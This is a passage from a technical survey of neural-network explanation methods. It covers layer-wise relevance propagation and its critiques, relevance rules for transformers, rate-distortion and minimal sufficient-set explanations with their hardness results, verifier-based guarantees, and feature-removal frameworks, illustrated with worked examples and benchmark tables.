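At t = 1 only zero or negative terms remain, so the neuron must have reached zero by then. It does so at t = z_k / Σ_i a_i w⁺_ik. Each activation with a positive weight has now fallen by t · a_j, and its message is c_k w_jk t a_j. Since c_k z_k is just R_k, the message becomes

R_j←k = [ a_j w⁺_jk / Σ_i a_i w⁺_ik ] · R_k.

The positive-weight rule divides a neuron's relevance, R_k, among the inputs that excite it, in proportion to how much each contributes, and assigns none to the inputs that inhibit it. The messages are never negative and always add up to R_k.

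Montavon and colleagues call an explanation consistent if it has both of these properties. As they note, attributing the whole output to the first pixel would also be consistent, so the justification for an explanation has to come from the root points.

It also has to come from the claim that c_k is constant. After one step down, the factor for neuron j is

c_j = Σ_k w⁺_jk R_k / Σ_i a_i w⁺_ik,

which clearly varies with the activations. The tutorial by Montavon and colleagues argues that it varies only slightly, because any one activation enters through two nested sums that dilute its effect. This is plausible when layers are wide, but it isn't a proof.

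### Different root points, different rules

Moving the root point changes the rule. Samek and colleagues proved that a widely used family, LRP-γ, corresponds to letting the positively weighted activations fall 1 + γ times as fast as the others on the way to the root point. The message for neuron j is then c_k · t · a_j (w_jk + γ w⁺_jk). The requirement that the messages add up to R_k fixes t, and for a neuron without an added constant this gives

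R_j←k = [ a_j (w_jk + γ w⁺_jk) / Σ_i a_i (w_ik + γ w⁺_ik) ] · R_k.

When γ = 0, this is the simplest rule, LRP-0, which divides relevance among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, positive or negative. As γ grows, the rule approaches the positive-weight rule.

Montavon and colleagues derived two more rules for the first layer, where the inputs are data instead of activations. One rule is for inputs that can be any real numbers. It uses the nearest root point, which makes each input's share proportional to its squared weight. The other is for pixels, which have a minimum and a maximum value. It uses a root point on the line from the input to an image in which every pixel with a positive weight is at its minimum and every pixel with a negative weight is at its maximum.

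For example, the single neuron ReLU(x1 − x2) outputs 1 at (2, 1), and any point with x1 = x2 is a root point.

| Rule | Root point | Relevance of x1 | Relevance of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | (2/3, 2/3) | 4/3 | −1/3 |
| Positive-weight | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Pixel rule, inputs from 0 to 2 | (4/3, 4/3) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Squared-weight | (3/2, 3/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

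Every row adds up to 1, but x2 has a negative score in the first two rows, zero in the third and a positive score in the last two. The original advice was to choose the rule by the type of input, but that doesn't determine the choice here because all five root points are possible inputs between 0 and 2.

### Two networks for the same maximum

For non-negative inputs, ReLU(x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) equals the larger of x1 and x2. At (x1, x2) = (2, 1), both hidden units output 1, so each receives relevance 1. ReLU(x2) passes its relevance to x2, and ReLU(x1 − x2) passes its relevance to x1, the only input with a positive weight in that unit. The positive-weight rule therefore gives relevances of (1, 1).

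Swapping the two features gives another network that computes the same maximum, ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2 − x1). Its hidden units output 2 and 0. The active unit takes only x1 as input, so the explanation is (2, 0).

The three-unit network that Montavon and colleagues used for this function gives yet another answer:

| Network | Hidden outputs | LRP-0 | Positive-weight rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) | 1, 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
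| ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2 − x1) | 2, 0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Montavon and colleagues' network | 1, 0, 3 | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |

The last result equals the Shapley value for every non-negative input, not only (2, 1), because of that particular network's symmetry. The relevance model is exact at the hidden layer in all three networks, so approximation error can't explain the disagreement.

LRP-0 gives the same answer for each network because it reduces to slope times input, and the slopes depend only on the function the network computes. When γ is above 0, the LRP-γ result also depends on the network's structure. For the first network it is ((2 + 2γ)/(1 + 2γ), 2γ/(1 + 2γ)), which starts at (2, 0) when γ = 0, reaches (4/3, 2/3) at γ = 1 and approaches (1, 1) as γ grows, while for the second it is (2, 0) for every γ.

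Montavon and colleagues used their network to argue for continuity, meaning that nearly identical inputs should get nearly identical explanations. The positive-weight rule's explanations change smoothly across the line x1 = x2, where those of slope-based methods jump. They also change smoothly in the other two networks, but the results there are odd. At (2, 2), where neither feature has an advantage, one network gives (0, 2) and the other (2, 0). Continuity is a reason to prefer the rule to raw slopes, but it doesn't determine which of the three answers is right.

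Anyone who demands implementation invariance will reject the method. A supporter can reply that the networks do work differently. One always passes on the second rating and adds any amount by which the first exceeds it, and the other does the same with the ratings swapped.

### What supporters gain

The practical case rests largely on speed. One forward pass computes the activations and one backward pass distributes the relevance, however many features there are. In 2021 Samek and colleagues measured how many explanations per second three methods produced for two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. One of the methods, occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls.

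| Classifier | LRP | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 204.1 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 188.7 | 8.7 | 4.0 |

The absolute running times are now out of date, and the ratios depend on the settings. For example, integrated gradients used 25 evaluations per image, and using fewer would have been faster but cruder. Even so, LRP took only about three times as long as a single prediction, which made it practical to explain every example in a large data set.

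LRP is fast but less convenient than occlusion because it requires access to every layer, whereas occlusion works even on a model available only through an online service.

The method also avoids the loss of relevance that occurs in ordinary Taylor decomposition. On the handwritten digits, the relevance of the pixels added up to the network's output. Montavon and colleagues had proved that this must happen for that kind of network, so it is little evidence that the relevance went to the right pixels. For large image classifiers, the heatmaps covered whole objects, such as both frogs in a picture of two, while plain slopes highlighted a few scattered pixels.

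The large classifiers did not quite fit the theory. Montavon and colleagues treated the positive constants in some of them as extra neurons that could absorb relevance, and skipped the normalisation layers. The later tutorial recommends choosing or training a model that suits the method, with few fully connected layers and no positive constants. If the heatmaps still look unsatisfactory, it suggests trying more rules and keeping the one that does best on the feature-deletion test. This is sensible engineering, but the choice of rule then depends on test results rather than the theory.

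### The dispute over root points

Researchers questioned the heatmaps before they questioned the theory. Gu, Yang and Tresp found that LRP's explanations did not discriminate between classes, and they proposed a contrastive version. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) examined eight methods that send modified signals backward, including LRP and deep Taylor. For every method except DeepLIFT, the explanations did not depend on the parameters in the later layers, so scrambling the part of the network that makes the final decision would leave the heatmap unchanged.

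Under the positive-weight rule, no message is negative, so each layer mixes the relevance further and nothing cancels out. Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first sends 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second sends 40% and 60%. After three such layers, relevance that began at the first neuron is divided about 58 to 42, and relevance that began at the second is divided about 56 to 44. In a deep network, the result hardly depends on where the relevance started, even though the starting point represents the class.

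Sixt and Landgraf (2022) then asked, in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, whether the theory itself was at fault. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is guaranteed to be exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. They proved that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the area where root points are allowed, because each layer's root point must still lie in a single linear region of the rest of the network. These regions can be tiny in a deep network, so finding a meaningful root point remains difficult.

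They then considered two cases. If the root points stay fixed while the input varies slightly, the relevance must have the form

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃),

where ∇f is the list of slopes and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. With a root point at zero that has no relevance of its own, this is just slope times input. Deep Taylor decomposition would then bring back the unstable slopes it was meant to replace.

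The running example shows how the positive-weight rule avoids this result. In the first network, raising x2 from 1 to 1.5 leaves the output at 2, and the slope for x2 is zero, so fixed root points would leave the relevance unchanged. Under the rule, the relevance changes from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1.5) because the root point for ReLU(x1 − x2) is (x2, x2), which shifts as x2 changes.

But once expansion points can move with the input, the theory permits too many explanations. Suppose a neuron's relevance is a − ã, where its activation a is 2 and the expansion point ã is 1. The relevance is 1. The next step down uses the slope of this relevance with respect to a. If ã is fixed, the slope is 1. If ã follows the formula 2a − 3, it still equals 1 when a is 2, but the slope is −1, and the relevance passed to the layer below changes sign. Deep Taylor decomposition recommends expansion points that make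 the relevance zero but has no rule for how they should move with the input. Sixt and Landgraf concluded that a suitable choice of expansion points could justify any explanation.

This applies more to the general theory than to the software people run. The usual rules treat c_k as constant without calculating how the root points move, so they don't produce arbitrary heatmaps by accident. But this shortcut is valid only if the root points stay where the slopes are constant, and Sixt and Landgraf checked whether they do.

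Sixt and Landgraf built a network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and no positive constants, and computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, only 38.70% of the root points had the same slopes as the input, and 13.85% gave exactly the same output as the input, so those points cannot explain where the output came from. The theory requires every root point to have the same slopes as the input, but none of the rules they tested reached 100%. The test was lenient, since two different regions can have equal slopes. It also covered only one small, untrained network, which is enough to refute a general guarantee but doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse because they have more regions. The rules still conserve relevance, but this result removes the justification for calling them Taylor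 expansions of the network.

Arras and colleagues found that the positive-weight rule picked out the right objects when a network answered questions about pictures of simple shapes. In the method's defence, they suggested that its insensitivity to later layers might dominate only in networks with very many layers. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The heatmap looked the same when they asked for an explanation of a wrong answer, but changed considerably when they changed the question. They traced the difference to the network's design, which combines the question with the image features before the final layers. A heatmap could therefore mark the right object without showing anything about why the network preferred one answer to another.

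Using different rules in different layers helps somewhat. Heatmaps change with the class when LRP-0 is used in the fully connected layers and the positive-weight rule below them. Sixt and Landgraf accepted this but replied that the upper layers can then only brighten or dim the cells of a coarse grid, perhaps eight by eight, over a pattern the lower layers have already fixed.

Another proposal, PatternAttribution, learns the root point from data. As *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes it, the method treats each input as a signal plus a disturbance, uses the disturbance as the root point, and requires the estimated disturbance to be uncorrelated with the output. Suppose x1 is a signal plus interference and x2 measures the interference alone, so that a model recovers the signal by computing x1 − x2. At (2, 1) the interference is 1,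 the root point is (1, 1), and all the relevance goes to x1. This gives a reason for one row of the table of rules, but because that reason comes from the data, it would not carry over to other data. PatternAttribution also doesn't solve the problem of the later layers, since it was among the methods that failed the 2019 test.

Neither proposal restores the general theory, and Sixt and Landgraf said they saw no way to repair it. More recent papers still use the theory. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) presents the root point and the treatment of the constants as two design choices. That description is fair, but it is more modest than calling the theory a foundation for LRP.

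### Transformers and model internals

The derivation was for ReLU networks, but current language models are transformers. Their attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input: a weight that sets how much one word draws on another, and a value that carries the other word's content. Their normalisation layers rescale each activation by the spread of all activations in the layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that LRP needs new rules for both operations. Early versions applied LRP only inside the attention blocks and left out the other main part of each layer.

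Assigning relevance as slope times input breaks conservation when two inputs are multiplied. If an attention weight of ½ multiplies a value of 4, the result is 2, but the rule assigns 2 to the weight and another 2 to the value, twice the amount available. One remedy is to split the relevance equally between the two factors. Another is to treat the attention weight as a fixed number and send all the relevance to the value, but then the method no longer explains why the model attended to that word. For normalisation, a common workaround treats the spread as constant. These are further choices of the kind that root points were supposed to justify.

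Sixt and Landgraf showed why the original argument doesn't carry over directly to networks with curved functions in place of ReLUs. In these networks, every expansion adds another order of derivative, so a network of n layers involves derivatives of order n. Nobody knows how such high-order derivatives behave, and the practical rules don't use them.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, is now a common set of rules for transformers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses an efficient form that multiplies the input by a modified gradient, computed in one backward pass. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies the AttnLRP rules to models that handle both images and text, scoring individual tokens (words, parts of words or pieces of an image) to reduce unsupported statements. That paper still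 introduces LRP through deep Taylor decomposition.

Other researchers have found gaps in these rules or made them easier to apply. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier versions for transformers left out the contribution of a word's position. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which uses the record of operations that deep-learning software already keeps for computing gradients. Each operation distributes its relevance once it has received all of it from the operations above, so nobody has to write a separate implementation for each architecture.

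Relevance can also help explain a model's internals. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) identifies the attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, that carry important information and highlights the relevance that passes through them. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) attributes outputs to a model's components. A related method, RelP, uses relevance to find circuits, groups of components that carry out a task together.

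For this kind of work, it is not a drawback that the explanation depends on how the network is built. At (2, 1), the unit that subtracts one rating from the other contributes 1 to the maximum in the first network and 0 in the second, and an explanation of that unit's role should report those values.

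## The case for explanation as the smallest sufficient set of inputs

The positive-weight rule gave x2 a relevance of 1, 0 or ½ in three networks that all compute max(x1, x2). Some researchers avoid assigning shares by asking which features we could forget and still know what the model will predict. At (2, 1), someone who knows that x1 is 2 hardly needs x2 to work out the maximum. On this view, the explanation is the smallest set of features that keeps the output nearly unchanged while the other features vary.

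### A shorter description of the input

The idea comes from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. Saving a photograph as a smaller file, for example, loses more detail. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, expressed this trade-off as a function that gives how short a description can be on average for any limit on the expected error.

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, applied this to predictions. Their description is a set S of features, its length is the number of features in S, and the error is the change in the model's output. They keep the features in S at their actual values and fill in the rest at random from a reference distribution. If y is the resulting input, the distortion of S is

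D(S) = E[ ½ (f(x) − f(y))² ],

and the rate-distortion function gives the size of the smallest set that keeps the distortion within a limit ε:

R(ε) = min { |S| : D(S) ≤ ε }.

Any set within the limit is a relevant set, and a smallest one is the explanation.

In the running example, suppose an absent rating is 0 or 2 with equal chance. If we know neither rating, the maximum falls from 2 to 0 when both are 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so D(∅) = ½ · ¼ · 2² = ½. If we know only x2, the maximum falls from 2 to 1 when x1 is 0, which happens half the time, so D({2}) = ½ · ½ · 1² = ¼. If we know x1, the maximum is 2 whatever x2 is, so D({1}) = 0. For any limit on D below ¼, the explanation is x1 alone.

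The result depends on the reference distribution, as Shapley values do. If an absent rating is 0 or 3, x2 can exceed x1, so D({1}) rises to ¼ and only the two features together have zero distortion.

Distortion depends only on the model's outputs, so all three networks for the maximum receive the same explanation. It also deals well with the two-feature model of Létoffé and colleagues, in which x1 alone fixed the output and yet had a Shapley value of 0. There D({1}) is 0 and D({2}) is 1/16, so x1 is the explanation. Macdonald and colleagues split the distortion into two parts, which show why the results differ:

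D(S) = ½ (f(x) − E[f(y)])² + ½ Var[f(y)].

The Shapley value uses only the average, E[f(y)]. With neither feature known, that model's average output is ¾, close to the actual output of 1, but the individual outputs range from −½ to 3/2, a spread that the variance term measures.

A sufficient set of inputs doesn't show how much each feature contributed or in which direction. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) accept this limitation in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*. They argue that looking for a set makes particular sense for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

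### Why the smallest set is hard to find

As with Shapley values, there are soon too many subsets to check them all. To find out whether a faster search exists, Macdonald and colleagues studied models whose features and output are each 0 or 1, with an absent feature equally likely to be either. In this setting, a set of features preserves the prediction with probability at least δ exactly when its distortion is at most (1 − δ)/2. For example, a probability of at least 99% corresponds to a distortion of at most 0.005.

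A companion paper, *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019), proved that deciding whether such a set exists with at most k features is NP^PP-complete, for any δ from ½ up to but not including 1. NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check. PP contains questions about majorities, such as whether more than half of all possible inputs make a circuit output 1. Finding a small relevant set combines both difficulties, because there are too many sets to try and checking even one means answering a majority question. The proof concerns logical circuits, but it applies to neural networks too because ReLU networks of moderate size can imitate these circuits.

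We can get around the difficulty of checking a set by filling in the absent features at random many times and counting how often the prediction stays the same. This works unless the true probability is very close to δ. But Wäldchen and colleagues showed that finding a small set remains hard even if we ignore such borderline cases. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number of features and α is any number between 0 and 1. Keeping all the features gives a set at most d times larger than the smallest, so the theorem rules out any guarantee that is much better than that.

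The proof turns a logical formula into a model whose smallest relevant set reveals whether the formula can be true. For a formula with three variables and δ = 0.9, the construction goes like this:

1. Replace each variable with five yes-or-no features, and count the variable as true only if all five are 1.
2. Add an override of 1,001 more features, which makes the output 1 if all of them are 1.
3. Ask for an explanation of the input where every feature is 1. The override ensures that the output is 1 there, whether or not the formula can be true.
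4. Suppose some assignment makes the formula true. Fix the features of its true variables at 1 and randomise everything else. Each of the other variables comes out true by accident with probability 1/32, so the assignment survives at least 29/32 of the time, which is just over 90%. A set of at most 15 features is therefore enough.
5. Suppose no assignment makes the formula true. Then only the override can produce a 1, and leaving out even one of its features halves the probability. The set needs all 1,001.

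An algorithm that could tell whether the smallest sufficient set has 15 inputs or 1,001 would solve satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem. If we make the override much longer, even a very rough estimate of the smallest size would be enough to solve it.

These theorems describe the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to explain. Macdonald and colleagues took them as justification for using heuristics, which often work but come with no guarantee. Shapley values also require a lot of computation, but sampling can approximate them in many cases. A program that searches for the smallest sufficient set may return one far larger than necessary, and the user has no efficient general way to find out. The framework therefore clearly defines the right explanation but gives no practical way to find it.

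### From a set to a mask

Macdonald and colleagues replaced the set with a mask, a list of numbers s = (s1, ..., sd) between 0 and 1. A feature with s_i = 1 keeps its value, a feature with s_i = 0 is fully random, and anything in between is a mixture:

y_i = s_i x_i + (1 − s_i) n_i,

where n_i is the random value. The size of the set becomes the sum of the mask, and the problem is to minimise

D(s) + λ (s1 + ... + sd).

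A larger λ means a heavier penalty for keeping features. Gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks, can now improve the mask in small steps.

For max(x1, x2) at (2, 1), again with absent ratings of 0 or 2, the best mask at λ = 0.1 is (0.9, 0). This agrees with the exact answer, but the 0.9 is 1 − λ, not x1's share of the output. Gradient descent can also get the wrong answer. If it starts at (0.2, 0.6), small steps lead to (0, 0.8), which keeps x2 and drops x1. The objective is 0.34 there, compared with 0.095 at the best mask, but gradient descent stays because every small change increases it.

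Estimating the distortion at every step also takes a lot of computation. Instead of sampling, Macdonald and colleagues passed an approximate mean and variance through the network layer by layer, treating each layer's activations as if they were normally distributed. This is fast, but it makes the result depend partly on the network's structure again, because two networks that compute the same function may produce different approximation errors.

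In 2019 they tested the method on 50 images each from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and STL-10, a collection of colour photographs. They compared it with LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, SHAP, LIME and three gradient-based methods. For each explanation, they started with random pixels, replaced them with the real ones in order of relevance, and recorded how quickly the distortion fell. They repeated this with 512 random starting images for each digit and 64 for each photograph.

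Distortion fell fastest with the new method on MNIST. The same was true on STL-10 while few pixels had been restored, but other methods did better once more had been restored. Macdonald and colleagues had expected something like this, because the penalty favours masks that single out a few pixels and leaves the rest poorly ordered.

The test measures almost exactly what the method minimises, while the other methods were designed for other purposes. The hardness theorems left open whether gradient descent would find small sets, so the result is good evidence that the approximations work. It is weaker evidence that the explanations are better in other ways.

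The user still has to choose λ, which Macdonald and colleagues set by trying several values on one image from each collection. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) proposes fixing the total size of the mask and minimising the distortion instead. This makes it easier to ask for a specific number of pixels, such as the 50 most important, but the user still has to choose that number.

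### Masking edges and shapes instead of pixels

The smallest set also depends on how we describe the input. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen et al., 2021) gives the example of a model whose output depends mainly on the direction of a point from the origin. If we describe the point by angle and distance, the angle alone is enough to preserve the output, but if we use horizontal and vertical positions, we need both.

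CartoonX applies this idea to images. It first converts an image into wavelet coefficients, which record horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail at several scales, and a coarse version of the whole image. It then looks for a mask on these coefficients and converts the result back into an image. A large smooth area needs only a few coefficients, while sharp edges need many. An edge that remains despite the penalty on keeping coefficients is therefore probably one that the classifier needs.

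Kolek and colleagues tested CartoonX on 100 random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Its distortion fell faster at first than that of the pixel-based methods. A random choice of wavelet coefficients did no better than a random choice of pixels, so the advantage didn't come simply from describing images with wavelets instead of pixels. But CartoonX was slow, taking 45 seconds per explanation on a graphics card of the time, compared with about half a second for integrated gradients.

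Kolek and colleagues thought CartoonX would be most useful for explaining mistakes. One classifier labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper". In the CartoonX image, the man seems to be holding a baby, and they suggested that the network had associated his pose with babies and babies with diapers. This is plausible, but the image doesn't prove it, because a blurred dog could look like a baby to a person whatever the network had learned. They also published examples in which they could make no sense of the explanation.

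### Sufficient reasons and rival explanations

Logicians had already reached a similar definition. A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation or prime implicant, is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva used such sets to decide which features are relevant. For yes-or-no features, a set guarantees the prediction exactly when its distortion is zero, provided that every combination of values for the features outside the set has some chance of occurring.

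But a minimal set is not always a smallest set. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which x1 alone guarantees a prediction, and x2 and x3 together also guarantee it. The set {x2, x3} is minimal because neither input is enough alone, but {x1} is smaller.

There may also be several smallest sets. Suppose the lender approves applicants if the higher of their two credit ratings is at least 1. For the applicant with ratings of 2 and 1, either rating alone guarantees approval. {x1} and {x2} are therefore both smallest sets, and there is no reason to prefer one over the other as the explanation.

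*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* shows why this matters to the person affected. The 2022 paper describes an applicant turned down by a university, with two sufficient reasons for the decision:

- a failed essay and a failed interview;
- a test score below 1450, a medium grade average and a failed interview.

The smallest-set rule reports the first reason and omits the second, so the applicant might rewrite the essay and be rejected again for the second. The paper also computes necessary reasons, which are minimal sets of conditions where every sufficient reason depends on at least one condition in the set. The failed interview alone is a necessary reason because it appears in both sufficient reasons.

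A fuller answer would give all the sufficient reasons, but *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) points out that their number can grow exponentially. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) therefore combines them into a single logical formula, called the complete reason. For models in certain circuit forms, an algorithm can compute this formula in time proportional to the circuit's size, however many sufficient reasons it contains. This answers the objection about uniqueness, because the complete reason doesn't depend on which sufficient set is found first. However, the explanation is no longer brief, and the method's use is limited because neural networks don't normally come in these forms.

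### Computing sets with a guarantee

For neural networks, researchers use verifiers, programs that try to prove that a network's prediction stays the same for every input in some region. The usual procedure starts with all the features in the set and frees them one at a time. If the verifier can prove that the prediction doesn't change, the feature stays free, and otherwise it goes back into the set. The resulting set is minimal, but it can depend on the order in which features are freed. For the lender above, freeing x1 first leaves {x2}, and freeing x2 first leaves {x1}.

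Most of this work also limits how much the free features can change, for example by letting each pixel become only slightly lighter or darker. The resulting set protects the prediction against small changes to the other features, whereas a relevant set in the rate-distortion framework protects it when those features are replaced completely. The two sets can be very different for the same image.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduced the computation by merging neurons that behave alike and tracking the largest error this could cause. Any set sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. When the proof fails on the smaller network, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. They compared this with running the verifier on the full network, and with Anchors and SIS, two popular methods that look for sufficient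 sets by sampling. The images were handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB).

| Images | Anchors sets that were sufficient | SIS sets that were sufficient | Time per image, full network | Time per image, merged neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25% | 22% | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 3% | 0% | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| GTSRB | 17% | 6% | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

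The sampling methods failed the test most of the time, but the test was stricter than their goal, which is only to preserve the prediction with high probability. The guaranteed sets were not very concise. With a limit of 100 seconds, the faster guaranteed method kept an average of 204 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit, which is too many for a person to read easily as a reason.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) reported a much better result for Anchors on MNIST, with 97.5% of its sets passing. The paper used a different network and searched for changes that would break the prediction instead of proving that none existed. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, but a search can miss a counterexample that a proof would have to rule out.

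FAME reduces the dependence on order by freeing many features together. It calculates an upper limit on the combined effect of a group of features and frees the group only if an effect of that size could not change the prediction. Testing each feature separately is not enough, because features that are safe to vary alone may not be safe to vary together. In the lender example, either rating can vary safely while the other stays fixed, but if both vary the applicant may be refused. Using FAME, Boumazouza and colleagues produced the first guaranteed explanations of this approximate kind for a ResNet, a common deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Because the limits can overestimate the combined effect, the sets may contain features that an exact method would drop.

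Interactions make the smallest sufficient set hard to find. Without them, each free feature can lower the score by at most a fixed amount, so we can free the features with the smallest amounts first, as long as the total stays within the margin. The successful loan applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 1 scored 13, which is 3 above the threshold. Suppose income could fall to 4, which would lower the score by 3, and debt could rise to 3, which would lower it by 4. We can free income but not debt, so debt alone is the smallest sufficient set.

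In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied networks that add up separate components, each depending on a few features. They proved that finding the smallest sufficient set in these networks is as hard as in a general network, even if no component uses more than some fixed number of features. Under standard assumptions, a program would need exponentially many calls to the verifier in the worst case.

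They also found two ways around this. One is to limit how much the components overlap. The other is a stricter test that takes the worst value of a shared feature separately for each component. Suppose two components share x2 and contribute −2 and 3 when x2 is 0, but 3 and −2 when it is 1. The total is 1 either way, so x2 can safely vary. The stricter test adds the two −2s to get −4, so it keeps x2 in the set. Its guarantee remains valid, but the set may be larger than necessary. In tests on nine benchmarks, Refaeli and colleagues still obtained smaller sets than the usual one-at-a-time procedure did.

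Progress with other networks is slower. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends logical explanations to deeper networks by fixing the activations of some neurons. But according to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), verifiers don't yet scale to state-of-the-art models, so guaranteed explanations aren't yet available for the models people most want explained.

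### What goes in place of the missing features

Random filling creates unrealistic inputs, as it did for interventional Shapley values. A photograph that is mostly noise is an extreme case. The general framework of Kolek and colleagues therefore allows an inpainting network to fill the gaps with realistic content.

CartoonX decided against filling in the hidden part of the picture with an inpainting network. It gives the example of a network that paints a car whenever the visible part contains a traffic light. A classifier might rely entirely on the car, but the mask could leave the car out because the inpainting network would always put it back. This is the same dispute as the one over conditional and interventional Shapley values, and rate-distortion theory can't settle it because the theory takes the distribution as given.

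The mask can also create edges along the boundary between kept and deleted pixels (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022, *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*). If the classifier responds to those edges, the mask has preserved the prediction by adding evidence that wasn't in the original photograph. Earlier methods prevented this by requiring smooth masks, but a smooth mask can't separate a fine pattern from the background next to it.

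Their alternative, ShearletX, masks shearlet coefficients. Shearlets resemble wavelets, but they are long and thin and point in many directions, so they represent edges more efficiently. Kolek and colleagues proved that masking these coefficients can't create new edges in an idealised continuous image, and their experiments suggested that this holds well enough for digital images. Masks are therefore less likely to mislead readers with false edges, but the random filling still produces unnatural images.

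Bassan, Eliav and Gur changed the model instead, training networks to output a sufficient set along with each prediction. They included partly masked inputs in the training so that such inputs would be familiar to the networks. On MNIST, the sets contained 1.4% of the pixels when the training allowed for small worst-case changes, 0.65% when absent pixels were filled at random and 23.7% when they were set to zero. Each figure comes from a separately trained network, but the range shows how much the treatment of absent features can affect the size of an explanation.

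On ImageNet, the sets were tiny and took a fraction of a second to compute, but about one in five failed the sufficiency test, and the classifier's accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points. The method also requires training a new model, so it can't explain a decision an existing model has made.

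## Frameworks that try to contain the rival methods

Shapley values and smallest sufficient sets both hide some of the features and record what the model outputs, and they differ mainly in what they do with the results. Several researchers have concluded that the rival methods are special cases of a more general procedure. Lundberg and Lee's class of additive methods had six members in 2017, and later frameworks contain up to 26. Each framework fixes one part of the procedure and leaves other parts open, so we can ask which methods it reproduces and whether it gives any reason to prefer one way of filling in the open parts to another.

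### Three choices behind methods that remove features

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, start from a single idea, that a feature's influence is the effect of removing it. Three choices then define a method:

1. how to remove features from the model;
2. which behaviour of the model to measure;
3. how to summarise the measurements.

The choices are independent, so any combination gives a method. Covert and colleagues described 26 existing methods as such combinations and created more than 60 new methods from others.

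Some methods remove a feature by setting it to zero. Others blur it, draw a replacement from the data, fill the gap with a generative model, or train a separate model without the feature. After a proper removal, the output should depend only on the remaining features, but not every method achieves this. Blurring a photograph leaves a large object such as a mountain recognisable. When LIME removes a category from a table, it substitutes any category except the original, so the replacement still depends on the value it should hide.

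The measured behaviour can be the model's output, its error on one example, or its average error over a data set. If a high income raises the model's score for a borrower who later fails to repay, income had a positive influence on the output but a negative influence on accuracy.

The choice of summary matters even for max(x1, x2) at (2, 1). If missing features are set to zero, the function has only four outputs to summarise: 0 with no features, 2 with x1 alone, 1 with x2 alone and 2 with both.

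| Summary | A method that uses it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost when one feature is removed | Occlusion | (1, 0) |
| Output gained when one feature is added to none | Univariate predictors | (2, 1) |
| Average output of the sets containing the feature | RISE | (2, 1.5) |
| Average gain over all orders | SHAP | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Smallest set that keeps the output at 2 | Minimal image representation | {x1} |
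| Best set to delete | Meaningful Perturbations | {x1, x2} |

The last two rows are compatible because one concerns preserving the output and the other destroying it. Keeping x1 is enough to preserve the output, but destroying it requires deleting both features, because x2 alone still gives 1. Meaningful Perturbations minimizes the remaining output plus a penalty for each deleted feature, and deleting both is best for any penalty between 0 and 1.

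The grid makes it clearer how methods differ. Occlusion and a Shapley value with a zero reference differ only in how they summarize the results, while the conditional and interventional versions of SHAP differ only in how they remove features. But the grid excludes methods that don't remove features, such as integrated gradients, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition.

### Interactions as a common unit

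The first, second and fourth rows of the table differ only in how they treat the interaction between the two ratings. The Möbius transform makes this visible by turning the outputs v(S) into separate effects m(S), one for each set of features:

m(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |T|} v(T).

For a single feature, m({i}) is v({i}) − v(∅), the change when only that feature is present. For a pair, it is

m({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅),

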